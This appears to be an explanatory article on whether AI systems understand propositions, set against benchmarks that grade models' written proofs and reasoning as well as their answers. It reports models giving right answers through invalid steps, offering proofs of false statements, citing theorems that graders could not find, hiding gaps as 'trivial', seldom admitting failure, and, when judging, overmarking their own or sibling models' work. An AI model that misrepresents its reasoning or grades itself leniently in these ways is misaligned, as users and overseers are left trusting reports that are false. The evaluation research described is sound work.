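# Whether AI systems understand propositions or only reach correct conclusions

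## What understanding a proposition means and why a right answer does not settle it

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers all ask whether AI systems understand propositions or only reach correct conclusions. The question became pressing with large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, because they answer in fluent prose and give reasons that sound like a person's. People who rely on these answers want to know whether the next one will also be right, even if the question is unlike earlier ones. A record of correct answers may or may not assure them of that. Most of the evidence comes from logic and mathematics, where people can judge most exactly whether reasoning is correct.

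### Propositions, derivations and equivalence

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. It can be true or false, and a person can believe or doubt it. For example, the sentence "If the bakery is open, the lamp over its door is on" expresses a proposition. Logicians usually treat this sentence as false when the bakery is open and the lamp is off, and as true otherwise. If "closed" means "not open", then "If the lamp is off, the bakery is closed" is false in exactly the same case. The two sentences are therefore logically equivalent, which means that logic alone guarantees they are true in the same cases. "If the lamp is on, the bakery is open" is not equivalent to either, because it is false when the baker leaves the lamp on after closing, while the other two are still true. Philosophers disagree over whether equivalent sentences always have the same content.

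A derivation is a sequence of steps from premises to a conclusion, and a proof is a derivation in which every step is valid. Suppose a passer-by knows that the lamp is on whenever the bakery is open. She sees that the lamp is off and infers that the bakery is closed. Her neighbour has not looked at the lamp, but he reaches the same conclusion because he knows that today is Monday and that the bakery closes on Mondays. A child tosses a coin and also says "closed". An examiner who marks only the answers would give all three full marks.

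A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The program splits the question into tokens, and the network uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. A chain of thought is the reasoning text produced this way before the final answer. Because each new token depends on everything before it, the written steps can shape the answer, but they need not. The question alone may already make one answer so probable that the steps have little effect. Training does not by itself ensure that the steps are sound. Developers teach a model to predict existing text and then often reward it for correct final answers, and a model can do well at both while writing steps that do not follow from one another. The most common measure of success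 is final-answer accuracy, the share of questions on which the final answer matches the answer key, regardless of the reasoning before it.

### What it says, that it is true, and why

People tend to use the word "understanding" without distinguishing several things that a person or system might grasp about a proposition. One is what the proposition says. Someone who grasps this can tell which situations would make the sentence about the lamp true or false. Another is that the proposition is true. A third is why it is true, which here might be that the baker wired the lamp to the switch for the shop lights and cannot serve in the dark.

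A person can have some of these without the others. A tourist can understand the sentence without knowing whether it is true. If the notice is in a language she cannot read, a reliable friend can tell her that it is true, and she will know this without knowing what it means. A customer who has walked past a thousand times knows that the lamp is on whenever the shop is open, but may not know why. The electrician knows why, so he can also say what would happen if the baker rewired the switch. An AI system's verdict of "true" or "false" is direct evidence of whether it has the truth value right. Judging how well it understands the content or the reason requires a further inference about how it reached the verdict.

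Researchers have turned these distinctions into test questions for one narrow kind of target, algorithms. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala (2024) propose a five-level scale for understanding an algorithm and illustrate it with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The method divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing is left over. At level 1 the system computes the answer for an easy pair such as 24 and 15. At level 2 it shows each step for 462 and 948, and at level 3 it writes a program that works for any pair. Reid and Vempala point out that a hard-coded script could do all of this. Level 4 concerns why the algorithm behaves as it does. One example is the question of which whole number below 55 makes the method take the most steps when paired with 55. The answer is 34, because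 34 and 55 are neighbours in the Fibonacci sequence, so until the last step each number goes into the previous one only once and the remainders shrink as slowly as they can. Level 5 varies the case, for example with the question of whether doubling the larger number always adds divisions. It does not, since 3 and 2 take two divisions while 6 and 2 take one.

The scale's questions move from the result towards the reason, which improves on marking results alone, but the original difficulty remains. The fact about Fibonacci numbers is in many textbooks, so a system could recall "34" and the standard explanation, just as it could recall that the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 is 3.

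### Model-based and ability-based accounts

What would settle the matter depends on what understanding is. The most useful guide to that question is *Machine understanding* (2026), a review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, who are researchers in philosophy, psychology and computer science. They restate every claim about machine understanding as "S understands T", where S is a system and T a target, and ask whoever makes the claim to specify both. They do not defend a theory of their own. S could be a whole class of models, one trained model, a trained model with access to tools or to a person's instructions, or a model and its tools together. The choice matters in mathematics, where a model may use a calculator for its arithmetic, so that a good score reflects what the two can do together. T must be specified just as carefully, because a system might grasp what a theorem says without grasping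 why it holds, or the reverse.

On a model-based account, understanding means having internal properties, such as representations or algorithms, that match the structure of the thing understood. Chen and colleagues give two contrasting cases. In the first, researchers trained a language model on sequences of legal Othello moves, probed its internal activity, and found that it had recovered the states of the board and the rules. In the second, another group studied a system trained on taxi routes. It predicted routes well, but the street map implicit in its predictions contained impossible streets. On this account, the Othello result counts in favour of understanding and the taxi result counts against it, however good the taxi predictions were.

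These accounts have two weak points. First, nobody has settled which internal properties matter, and the techniques for finding them work only under limited conditions and can mislead. Second, an internal representation may go unused. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain demonstrably encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. Most of us would hesitate to say that he understands the law.

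On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. Some defenders emphasise the ability to make predictions or solve problems, others the ability to answer questions about what would have happened had something been different. The account has roots in Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word lies in its use, and the logician Jeremy Avigad has defended a version for mathematics. It also fits the practice of AI developers, who mostly compare systems by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. However, it is difficult to infer an ability from observed performance, because a finite set of answers is compatible with many abilities, some wide and some very narrow. Once developers optimise a system for a particular benchmark, its score also becomes poor evidence of what else it can do.

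Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP finds the answer in a table of observed distances for a finite set of times. EQUATION computes it from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance while the table records real falls. Dr Benchmark, who considers performance at least part of understanding, concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Decode, who considers performance only indirect evidence of understanding, prefers EQUATION, which has captured something about how time and distance depend on each other.

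The two scientists agree about every percentage but disagree about whether performance *constitutes* understanding or is merely *evidence* for it. On a model-based account, a benchmark score is evidence of understanding but not part of it, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever but not part of the fever. Even on an ability-based account, the score will rarely settle whether a system understands, because the ability in question almost always extends beyond the questions on the test. Given a time that is not in the table, EQUATION still produces a prediction, while LOOK-UP has nothing to return. Dr Benchmark could therefore keep her focus on abilities and still come to favour EQUATION because it generalises, which is a different reason from Dr Decode's.

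### History, experience and the choice of criterion

Some philosophers think understanding requires more than the right model or ability. One further requirement, which Chen and colleagues call "etiology-based", is that the model or ability must have come about through a suitable causal connection to the target. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, but would be in exactly the same internal state if it had instead talked to a second, very similar Alex. If we want to say that it understands the first patient and not the second, only its history can explain the difference. LOOK-UP does fairly well by this standard, since its table may have been filled with measurements of real falls, although what it understood as a result would be narrow and hardly the law of gravity. Another requirement is that understanding sometimes takes a feeling or a subjective point of view,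 as when a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is. It is unclear how this requirement applies to the falling-object systems.

Neither the history requirement nor the experience requirement matters very much for logic and mathematics. The dispute over history is strongest for words like "strawberry", because critics say that a system trained only on text has never had contact with a strawberry. Reid and Vempala observe that an algorithm is different, because a formal programming language can represent it exactly, so one might argue that a computer encounters the whole algorithm in code and examples. Something similar seems plausible for a proof. There is no accepted way to measure experience, and even mathematicians sometimes have a vivid sense of following an argument that turns out to be wrong.

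Much of the public dispute over whether AI systems understand comes from leaving the criterion for understanding unstated. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the positions by their criterion: competent behaviour for behaviourist positions, the organisation of internal states for functionalist and representational ones, and a connection to perception and action for grounding-based ones. He finds that the parties often disagree less about the facts than about which criterion a system must meet. He also notes that AI systems have solved research-level mathematics problems and still asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. People usually learn harder skills by building on easier ones, so a high mark in a hard examination is decent evidence that a person has the easier skills too, but it does not give the same assurance about an AI system.

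### Two thought experiments

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but by matching shapes according to the rules he produces answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding them. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The main reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Ned Block was among the first to make this reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and would still understand no Chinese. Levesque (2009) argues that this answer fails. He describes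 a simpler room in which, he contends, nobody could produce the required behaviour without the appropriate mental qualities.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues against defining intelligence by behaviour alone. He imagines programmers listing every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line. It responds sensibly to whatever the questioner types, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking. The main objection is that the list would be impossibly large. On a rough estimate that Block himself considers, it would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that a merely possible machine is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence *is*. Shieber's *There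 Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) argues on physical grounds that no memorising machine that could actually exist would get through a long enough conversation.

Searle's argument reaches further than Block's. Searle says his point holds for any program, so it applies to EQUATION as much as to LOOK-UP, and if he is right, no test of a program's reasoning can establish understanding in his sense. Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible answers disqualify a system, and he allows that Martians might think by processes unlike ours and be just as intelligent. He is writing about intelligence, and Chen and colleagues apply his example to understanding. Ben-Yami disputes even Block's narrower claim in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holding that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. If Block is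 right, though, a tester need not find human-like steps inside a machine and can begin by ruling out the disqualifying processes.

The size reply is less helpful for that purpose. Shieber may well be right about an open-ended conversation, but a benchmark is often a few hundred or a few thousand fixed questions, and a model's training text may have included them along with their answers. Block also remarked that a machine that only had to do as well as most people could combine a modest store of conversations with a bag of tricks. The tricks are the more realistic worry. Researchers say a system uses a shortcut when it gets right answers by relying on a feature that correlates with the answer but doesn't make it right. For example, a pupil who marks every statement containing the word "always" as false is using a shortcut, and will do fairly well on many school tests.

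### How much ten right answers prove

An invented example shows how weak the evidence from right answers can be, and what strengthens it. Suppose a system either derives its answers and is right 98% of the time, or uses a shortcut and is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions. It answers ten questions correctly. The usual measure of how strongly this favours derivation is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system derives its answers, divided by the probability of the same result if it uses the shortcut. If the questions are independent, meaning that for either kind of system success on one does not change the chance of success on the next, the probabilities for single questions multiply.

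| Result | If it derives | If it uses the shortcut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary item right | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 to 1 |
| Ten ordinary items right | 0.82 | 0.35 | 2.3 to 1 |
| One item right, where the shortcut succeeds 60% of the time | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.63 to 1 |
| Ten such items right | 0.82 | 0.006 | 135 to 1 |

Ten right answers out of ten on ordinary questions favour derivation over the shortcut by about 2.3 to 1. The same score on questions chosen so that the shortcut succeeds 60% of the time favours derivation by about 135 to 1. The system would have to answer 58 ordinary questions in a row correctly to provide evidence that strong. The conclusion also depends on the examiner's prior belief. If she thought the shortcut was ten times as likely as derivation, the probability of derivation would be about 19% after ten right answers on ordinary questions and about 93% after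 ten on the chosen questions.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which real tests often break. If all ten questions came from one template with only the names and numbers changed, a shortcut that works on one will probably work on all of them. In the extreme case, the ten answers provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio is 1.63 to 1 instead of 135 to 1.

The ratio also has a limit that asking more questions does not remove, because it compares derivation with only one shortcut, whose failures the examiner already knew how to provoke. Another shortcut that nobody has thought of might give the right answer to the chosen questions 97% of the time, and ten right answers would barely favor derivation over that shortcut.

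## Grading the written reasoning as well as the answer

An examiner who grades the written reasoning as well as the answer may catch shortcuts she did not anticipate, because a system that relied on a shortcut will often have no valid argument to write down. Teachers have long marked mathematics this way. In 2025 several research groups graded language models the same way and found many more right answers than valid arguments. By May 2026 the strongest model was writing nearly perfect proofs in competition mathematics, but most models still wrote supposed proofs of false statements.

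### From a full solution to a mark

Graders begin by telling the model to write out every step. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) warned the models that human judges would grade their proofs and deduct marks for skipping important steps. The problems came from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's best high-school mathematicians in which all six problems require a proof. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, so those models could not have seen the solutions in training.

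The next step is a rubric, which divides the marks among the parts of an acceptable solution. The USAMO awards seven points per problem but publishes no marking scheme, so the researchers wrote one from solutions they had found on a mathematics forum and checked. In Problem 1, solvers must prove that, for any positive integers k and d, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d once the odd number n is large enough. A solution earned one point for stating a formula that gives each digit, three for rearranging the formula into a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound itself and one for choosing a large enough n. Graders withheld the last point if the solution had not shown that nᵏ has at most k digits. A correct proof by another route could still earn full marks.

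Two graders independently marked each solution and recorded the first step that was wrong or inadequately explained. The first bad step matters most because later steps may follow validly from a false statement. Petrov and colleagues sorted these first failures into faulty logic, unproven assumptions, a hopeless strategy, and errors in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common. The benchmark ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the earliest mistake that experts have marked in a mathematical solution. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that several models trained to score individual steps did not generalize well to ProcessBench's harder problems.

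### Four outcomes, and a right answer from an invalid step

Finally, the graders score the answer and the reasoning separately, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The steps establish the answer | Silent reasoning failure |
| **Wrong answer** | A slip in stating the result of sound work | Open failure |

Final-answer accuracy counts the two outcomes in each row as the same. Shukla and colleagues call a right answer with invalid reasoning a "silent reasoning failure", and someone who grades only the answers will never notice it.

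Suppose the problem is to find the largest constant C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive numbers a and b. A solver tries a = b = 1 and finds that C can be at most 2. He tries a = 1 and b = 4, which allows C up to 2.5, and then a = 1 and b = 9, which allows C up to about 3.3. The smallest of these limits is 2, so he answers that C = 2. His answer is right, but his last step is invalid, because three pairs of numbers cannot show that 2 works for every pair. A valid solution would add that (√a − √b)² is never negative, which gives a + b ≥ 2√(ab) when multiplied out.

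The flaw leads to a wrong answer on the next problem. If the left side is a + 4b, the same three pairs allow C up to 5, 8.5 and about 12.3, so the solver answers 5. The correct value is 4, because at a = 4 and b = 1 the two sides are 8 and 2C. Grading the argument on the first problem, rather than only the answer, would have given warning of this error.

A model can also reason correctly and then state the wrong answer. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a model's solution to a word problem about two sisters planting flowers. The steps correctly show that each sister planted 5 flowers, but the solution ends with "Final Answer: 6".

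### How large the gap was in 2025

Petrov and colleagues tested eleven models four times on each problem. Each of the four graders had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for one. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the eleven scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Several of these models were already matching top students in contests graded only on a numerical answer. But the USAMO is also harder than those contests, so the low scores reflect difficulty as well as the demand for proof. To isolate the effect of requiring proof, graders have to mark both the answer and the reasoning of the same solution.

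*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) grades both the reasoning and the answer, using a benchmark called IneqMath. IMO medallists wrote 200 new inequality problems with easily checked answers. Some require finding the best constant, as in the example above, and others require deciding which of two expressions is larger. One language model judged the answer. Four more each looked for a particular flaw in the reasoning: generalising from a few cases, skipping a needed step, using a rounded number where an exact one was required, or miscalculating. A solution counted as correct overall only if all five judges passed it.

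Of the 29 models, Grok 3 mini had the highest score for answers, 71.5%, but its overall score was 6.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 62.5% for answers and 8.0% overall. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score, 21.0%, but got only 37.0% of the answers right. On average, 85% of a model's solutions skipped a needed step and 60% generalised from a few cases, while only 7% contained a miscalculation. Allowing longer reasoning raised o3's overall score to about 31% but left o1's at 8.0%.

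*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) was the largest human grading effort. Thirteen judges marked 5,062 proofs by six models and found 43% correct. For 112 problems from contests with definite final answers, the judges marked only proofs that ended in the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

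These losses are much smaller than the drop of 65 percentage points for Grok 3 mini on IneqMath. One likely reason is that a solver can often find the answer to an inequality problem by trying a few numbers, without finding a proof. Another is that the Open Proof Corpus guidelines allowed minor omissions that IneqMath's judges might have penalised. The size of the gap therefore depends on the model, the kind of problem and the marking standard.

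*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared short answers with proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems with short answers. IMO-ProofBench has 60 problems that require proofs, half of them basic and half advanced. Human experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. The rubric gives 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results and 0 for anything else, but the experts could award any whole number in between.

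| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO version) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |

The columns use different problems, so subtracting one from another does not measure silent failures. The models' rankings are more informative. Grok 4 was well ahead of GPT-5 and o3 on short answers but behind both on proofs. Deep Think's lead calls for some caution because its developers at Google DeepMind also built the benchmarks and used them while developing it.

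### What had changed by 2026

Models have since scored much higher. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports results from MathArena, a platform on which researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT keep testing new models. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO, whereas the best of the eleven models Petrov and colleagues tested scored 30% on the previous year's problems. The official jury of the 2025 Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, also marked several models' solutions. A DeepSeek system scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human contestants.

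| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

In competition mathematics, having to write a proof no longer seems to be much of an obstacle for the two strongest models, but it still was for the others. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as DeepSeek-v4-Pro on final answers but clearly worse on proofs. However, the USAMO has only six problems, and *Beyond Benchmarks* itself warns that such small sets can track the field's progress but cannot reliably rank models.

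The last column comes from BrokenArXiv, a test that takes statements from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers, alters them so that they are false, for instance by reversing an implication, and asks each model for a proof. A model passed if it recognised that the statement was false or admitted that it could not prove it, and failed if it offered a proof. GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2% on the USAMO, failed on 62% of the 87 false statements. These are research-level claims, harder than contest problems, and a request for a proof suggests that one exists. Even so, although nearly everything GPT-5.4 presented as a proof on contest problems was one, a proof it offers for a statement that might be false is weak evidence that the statement is true until someone checks the steps.

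### Asking for the rule behind the answer

Graders can apply the same idea outside mathematics by asking a system to state the rule it is following. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers built every puzzle around a simple concept such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The researchers asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the new grid and the rule in words.

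They then sorted the rules by hand. A "correct-intended" rule used the idea the designers intended, a "correct-unintended" rule fitted all the examples through another pattern, and an "incorrect" rule failed to fit them. One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 received the grid as text, with a number for each colour. Its rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gives the right output, but the numbers are arbitrary labels. If someone renumbered the colours, the puzzle would look the same to a person, but Claude's rule could give a different answer.

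With text input, o3 produced the right grid in 77.1% of cases at its best setting, compared with 73.0% for people. But the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did, so accuracy alone overstated how well the models grasped the ideas the puzzles were meant to test. Beger and colleagues do not call the unintended rules mistakes. Any small set of examples fits more than one rule, and "intended" means the rule people find natural.

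The researchers also found that accuracy could understate what the models had grasped. When they showed the models pictures of the grids, o3's accuracy at the same setting fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% when it could also run Python code, yet a substantial share of the rules still captured the intended idea. A grid counted as right only if every cell matched, and the models often misjudged even the size of the grid in the picture. A model could therefore state that the top and bottom objects should be removed and still produce the wrong grid, because the test also required it to read a picture cell by cell, a skill that had little to do with the idea.

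A stated rule is useful evidence only if it has some connection to the answer. Beger and colleagues checked a sample and found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of cases, whether or not the grid was correct. This agreement does not show that the model used the rule to produce the grid, which would take a different kind of experiment to establish.

Another approach is to require more outputs instead of a stated rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles of this type with ten test grids each, so that a rule that works by luck on one grid has nine more chances to fail. They tested only models with publicly available weights, and the best got 63% of individual grids right. Every model solved all ten grids in less than 24% of the puzzles. A model with 63% accuracy would solve all ten in 63% of puzzles if it always either applied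 the right rule perfectly or failed every grid, and in about 1% if its successes were scattered at random. The result lies between the two, which suggests that the models often found a rule that was only partly right or applied a good rule unreliably.

### Where graders go wrong

Human experts also make grading errors. In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues used this figure to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs independently with probability p, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives p ≈ 5%. The assumption of independence probably makes this estimate too low. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and an error subtle enough for one expert to miss is more likely than average to be missed by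 the other. When both miss it, their marks still count as agreement.

Human marking is also slow and expensive, so researchers have tried language models as judges, with poor early results. Petrov and colleagues asked three models to grade proofs, giving them the marking scheme, a correct solution and a sample grading. Human graders had given o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points out of 42, but o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5. It gave its highest mark, 23.8, to QwQ, which had received 1.2 from the human graders. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ gained from writing simpler solutions that were easier for the judge to follow. Another judge, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks, but it overmarked the four models from its own developer, OpenAI, by an average of 8.5 points and the seven others by 2.8.

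AI judges improved quickly. On the Open Proof Corpus, where they only had to decide whether a proof was correct, GPT-5 matched the human judges' verdict on 89.3% of a test set, close to the 90.4% agreement between humans. Three of the four models tested for this were worse at judging their own proofs than those of other models, which is a problem for any system meant to check its own work. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 83.1% of the whole test set.

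On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4's marks for three models' proofs were all within one percentage point of the final human marks. The other two judges were more lenient, mostly towards weaker work. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, compared with the human mark of 47.0%, but gave GPT-5.4's proofs exactly the human mark of 95.2%. A lenient judge has little to overlook in nearly perfect proofs, so it makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. The humans reviewed the proofs after the models had graded them, so the models' marks may have influenced the reviewers, which could partly explain GPT-5.4's close match.

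Model judges seem to grade written reasoning more reliably when each checks for one kind of error. Sheng and colleagues first asked a single model to judge whole solutions, but it agreed poorly with human labels. They then used separate judges for each kind of error. The judges for skipped steps and for rounding each agreed with people on 96% of the development solutions, but the judge for miscalculation agreed on only 71%. Because a solution had to pass every judge, one false alarm was enough to fail a sound proof.

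#### Omitted steps and fluent errors

It is hard to say when an omitted step in a proof is a flaw. No mathematician writes down every step, and a line such as "by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality" is enough for readers who know the theorem. Dekoninck and colleagues had to specify in their grading instructions how much a proof could leave out, and they refined these rules during a trial in which four judges marked some 300 proofs. Petrov and colleagues criticised o3-mini for repeatedly calling steps trivial when the validity of the proof depended on them, though an expert might call the same steps trivial. A teacher can ask a student for the missing lines, but the graders in the studies described here marked finished texts, so they could not tell whether the model could have supplied a missing step or was hiding a gap in its argument. A proof written for a computer program to check avoids this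 problem, because the program accepts only steps it can verify.

The opposite danger is that readers miss an error because the text reads well. In one USAMO solution, Claude 3.7 needed to choose a number that would make several coefficients all nonzero. It compared two candidates, argued that they could not both make the same coefficient zero, and concluded that a suitable choice must exist. This is like arguing that, since two buses are never late on the same day, one of them is always on time. The mistake is hard to spot because the algebra around it is correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro supported weak solutions with references to theorems that the graders could not find anywhere, and on Problem 6 it did so in all four attempts.

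Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus included a statement that the model had not solved the problem, and 109 of those came from o3. Petrov and colleagues note that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem.

#### A score without an answer key

Outside a benchmark, there is usually no answer key or expert at hand. Shukla and colleagues propose a score from 0 to 100 that would warn users of silent reasoning failures in these cases. It combines four quantities, each between 0 and 1. The first is the validity of the steps, as judged by a model from a different family, with extra weight on the weakest step. The second is how far the steps support the answer, which is partly tested by altering a key step to see whether the answer changes. The third is how often the model reaches the same answer on repeated attempts, and the fourth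 is how similar its reasoning is across the attempts that agree. The method also reports the earliest suspect step and gives no verdict when there is too little evidence.

The score is a weighted geometric mean, 100 × s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × s₃^w₃ × s₄^w₄, where the s are the four quantities and the weights w add up to 1. Because the quantities are multiplied, a zero in any of them makes the score 0, whereas an ordinary average of three 0.9s and a zero would still give 68. High values can partly make up for a low value that isn't zero. With equal weights, three quantities of 0.9 and a fourth of 0.1 give a score of 52.

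Shukla and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance but have not yet reported the results. They acknowledge that repeated attempts can agree because they share a misconception. Rewarding similar reasoning would also penalize a system that can prove a result in two quite different ways, although most people would take that ability as a sign of better understanding.

### What a valid solution leaves undecided

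A valid proof is much better evidence of understanding than a right answer, because the shortcuts that produce right answers seldom produce valid proofs. Someone who gave the most frequent answer to every IneqMath problem would get 18% of the answers right without giving a single valid argument.

Grading the reasoning does not rule out every way a model could reach a correct answer without understanding. The model could have memorised the proof, as LOOK-UP stored its distances. Researchers reduce this risk by using problems that are only hours old or that they commissioned, but they cannot be sure that the training text contains nothing closely similar. Three of the four best models in Petrov and colleagues' study were released after the USAMO problems became public. A written proof also does not show that the model used those steps to reach its answer.

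A proof can establish that a theorem is true without showing that its author understands why. Problem 4 of the 2025 USAMO concerns a triangle and asks for a proof that one point lies midway between two others. Nine of the 44 attempts were correct, but all nine relied on long algebraic calculation, and none contained a geometric idea that would explain why the point lies there. The graders were right to accept these proofs, because they were grading correctness rather than insight.

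## Proofs that a computer program can check

A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. It avoids two problems with human graders, who disagree about how much a proof may leave out and sometimes miss errors in fluent text. Researchers have used checkers to test language models on elementary logic, and in 2026 OpenAI used one to support new results in research mathematics. A checked proof leaves little doubt that the conclusion follows from the premises. It is weaker evidence that whoever produced the proof understood it, because programs that hardly anyone credits with understanding have produced valid proofs for decades.

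### How a checker reads a proof

Suppose that Ann buys bread if the bakery is open, goes to the café if the bakery is not open, and drinks coffee if she goes to the café. It follows that she buys bread or drinks coffee. The proof below uses natural deduction, a formal system for building proofs from assumptions with simple rules for "and", "or", "if" and "not". A stands for "the bakery is open", B for "Ann buys bread", C for "Ann goes to the café" and D for "Ann drinks coffee".

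| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If A then B | Premise |
| 2 | If not A then C | Premise |
| 3 | If C then D | Premise |
| 4 | A or not A | Excluded middle |
| 5 | A | Assumption |
| 6 | B | Modus ponens, lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | B or D | "Or" rule, line 6 |
| 8 | If A then (B or D) | Ends the assumption on line 5 |
| 9 | Not A | Assumption |
| 10 | C | Modus ponens, lines 2 and 9 |
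| 11 | D | Modus ponens, lines 3 and 10 |
| 12 | B or D | "Or" rule, line 11 |
| 13 | If not A then (B or D) | Ends the assumption on line 9 |
| 14 | B or D | Cases, lines 4, 8 and 13 |

The program reads from the top and keeps a list of the statements that later lines may use, starting with the three premises. It adds line 4 because the law of excluded middle allows "A or not A" for any statement A. Line 5 assumes A for the sake of argument, so the program adds A temporarily. Line 6 cites modus ponens, the rule that takes "if P then Q" together with P and gives Q. The program confirms that lines 1 and 5 are on the list, that they have the required forms, and that the result is exactly B. It accepts line 7 because B implies "B or" anything else.

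Line 8 ends the assumption that the bakery was open. The program removes lines 5 to 7 from the list, since they depend on that assumption, and adds "if A then (B or D)". Lines 9 to 13 treat the other case in the same way. The last rule needs an "or" statement and a conditional for each half of it, both with the same conclusion. The program finds these on lines 4, 8 and 13.

Suppose we replace lines 10 to 12 with a single line, "B or D, by the 'or' rule from line 6". The new line has the right conclusion, and everything after it works as before. A hurried reader might accept it because B appears on line 6, but the program rejects it because B left the list when line 8 ended the assumption that the bakery was open. The error is serious because the altered proof no longer uses lines 2 and 3, so "B or D" would have to follow from line 1 alone. But if the bakery is closed and Ann stays at home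 with a glass of water, line 1 is true and "B or D" is false.

At no point did the program need to know that A is about a bakery.

### Four things to do with a proof

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) used a checker of this kind to build ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks, and tested 24 language models on it. Most of the tasks use NDL, a natural-deduction language small enough that its full description fits in the prompt. The statements consist of bare letters, so a model cannot rely on what it remembers about a subject.

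In proof writing, the model receives premises and a goal and must write the whole proof. The 400 problems at the easiest level, PL1, are small, and three quarters of them involve at most three letters, which allow at most eight combinations of true and false.

In proof checking, the model receives a finished proof and must either accept it or give the location and kind of the first error. In 51% of cases, GPT-4o correctly judged whether the proof contained an error, which is about chance level. Its score fell to 23% when it also had to find the error.

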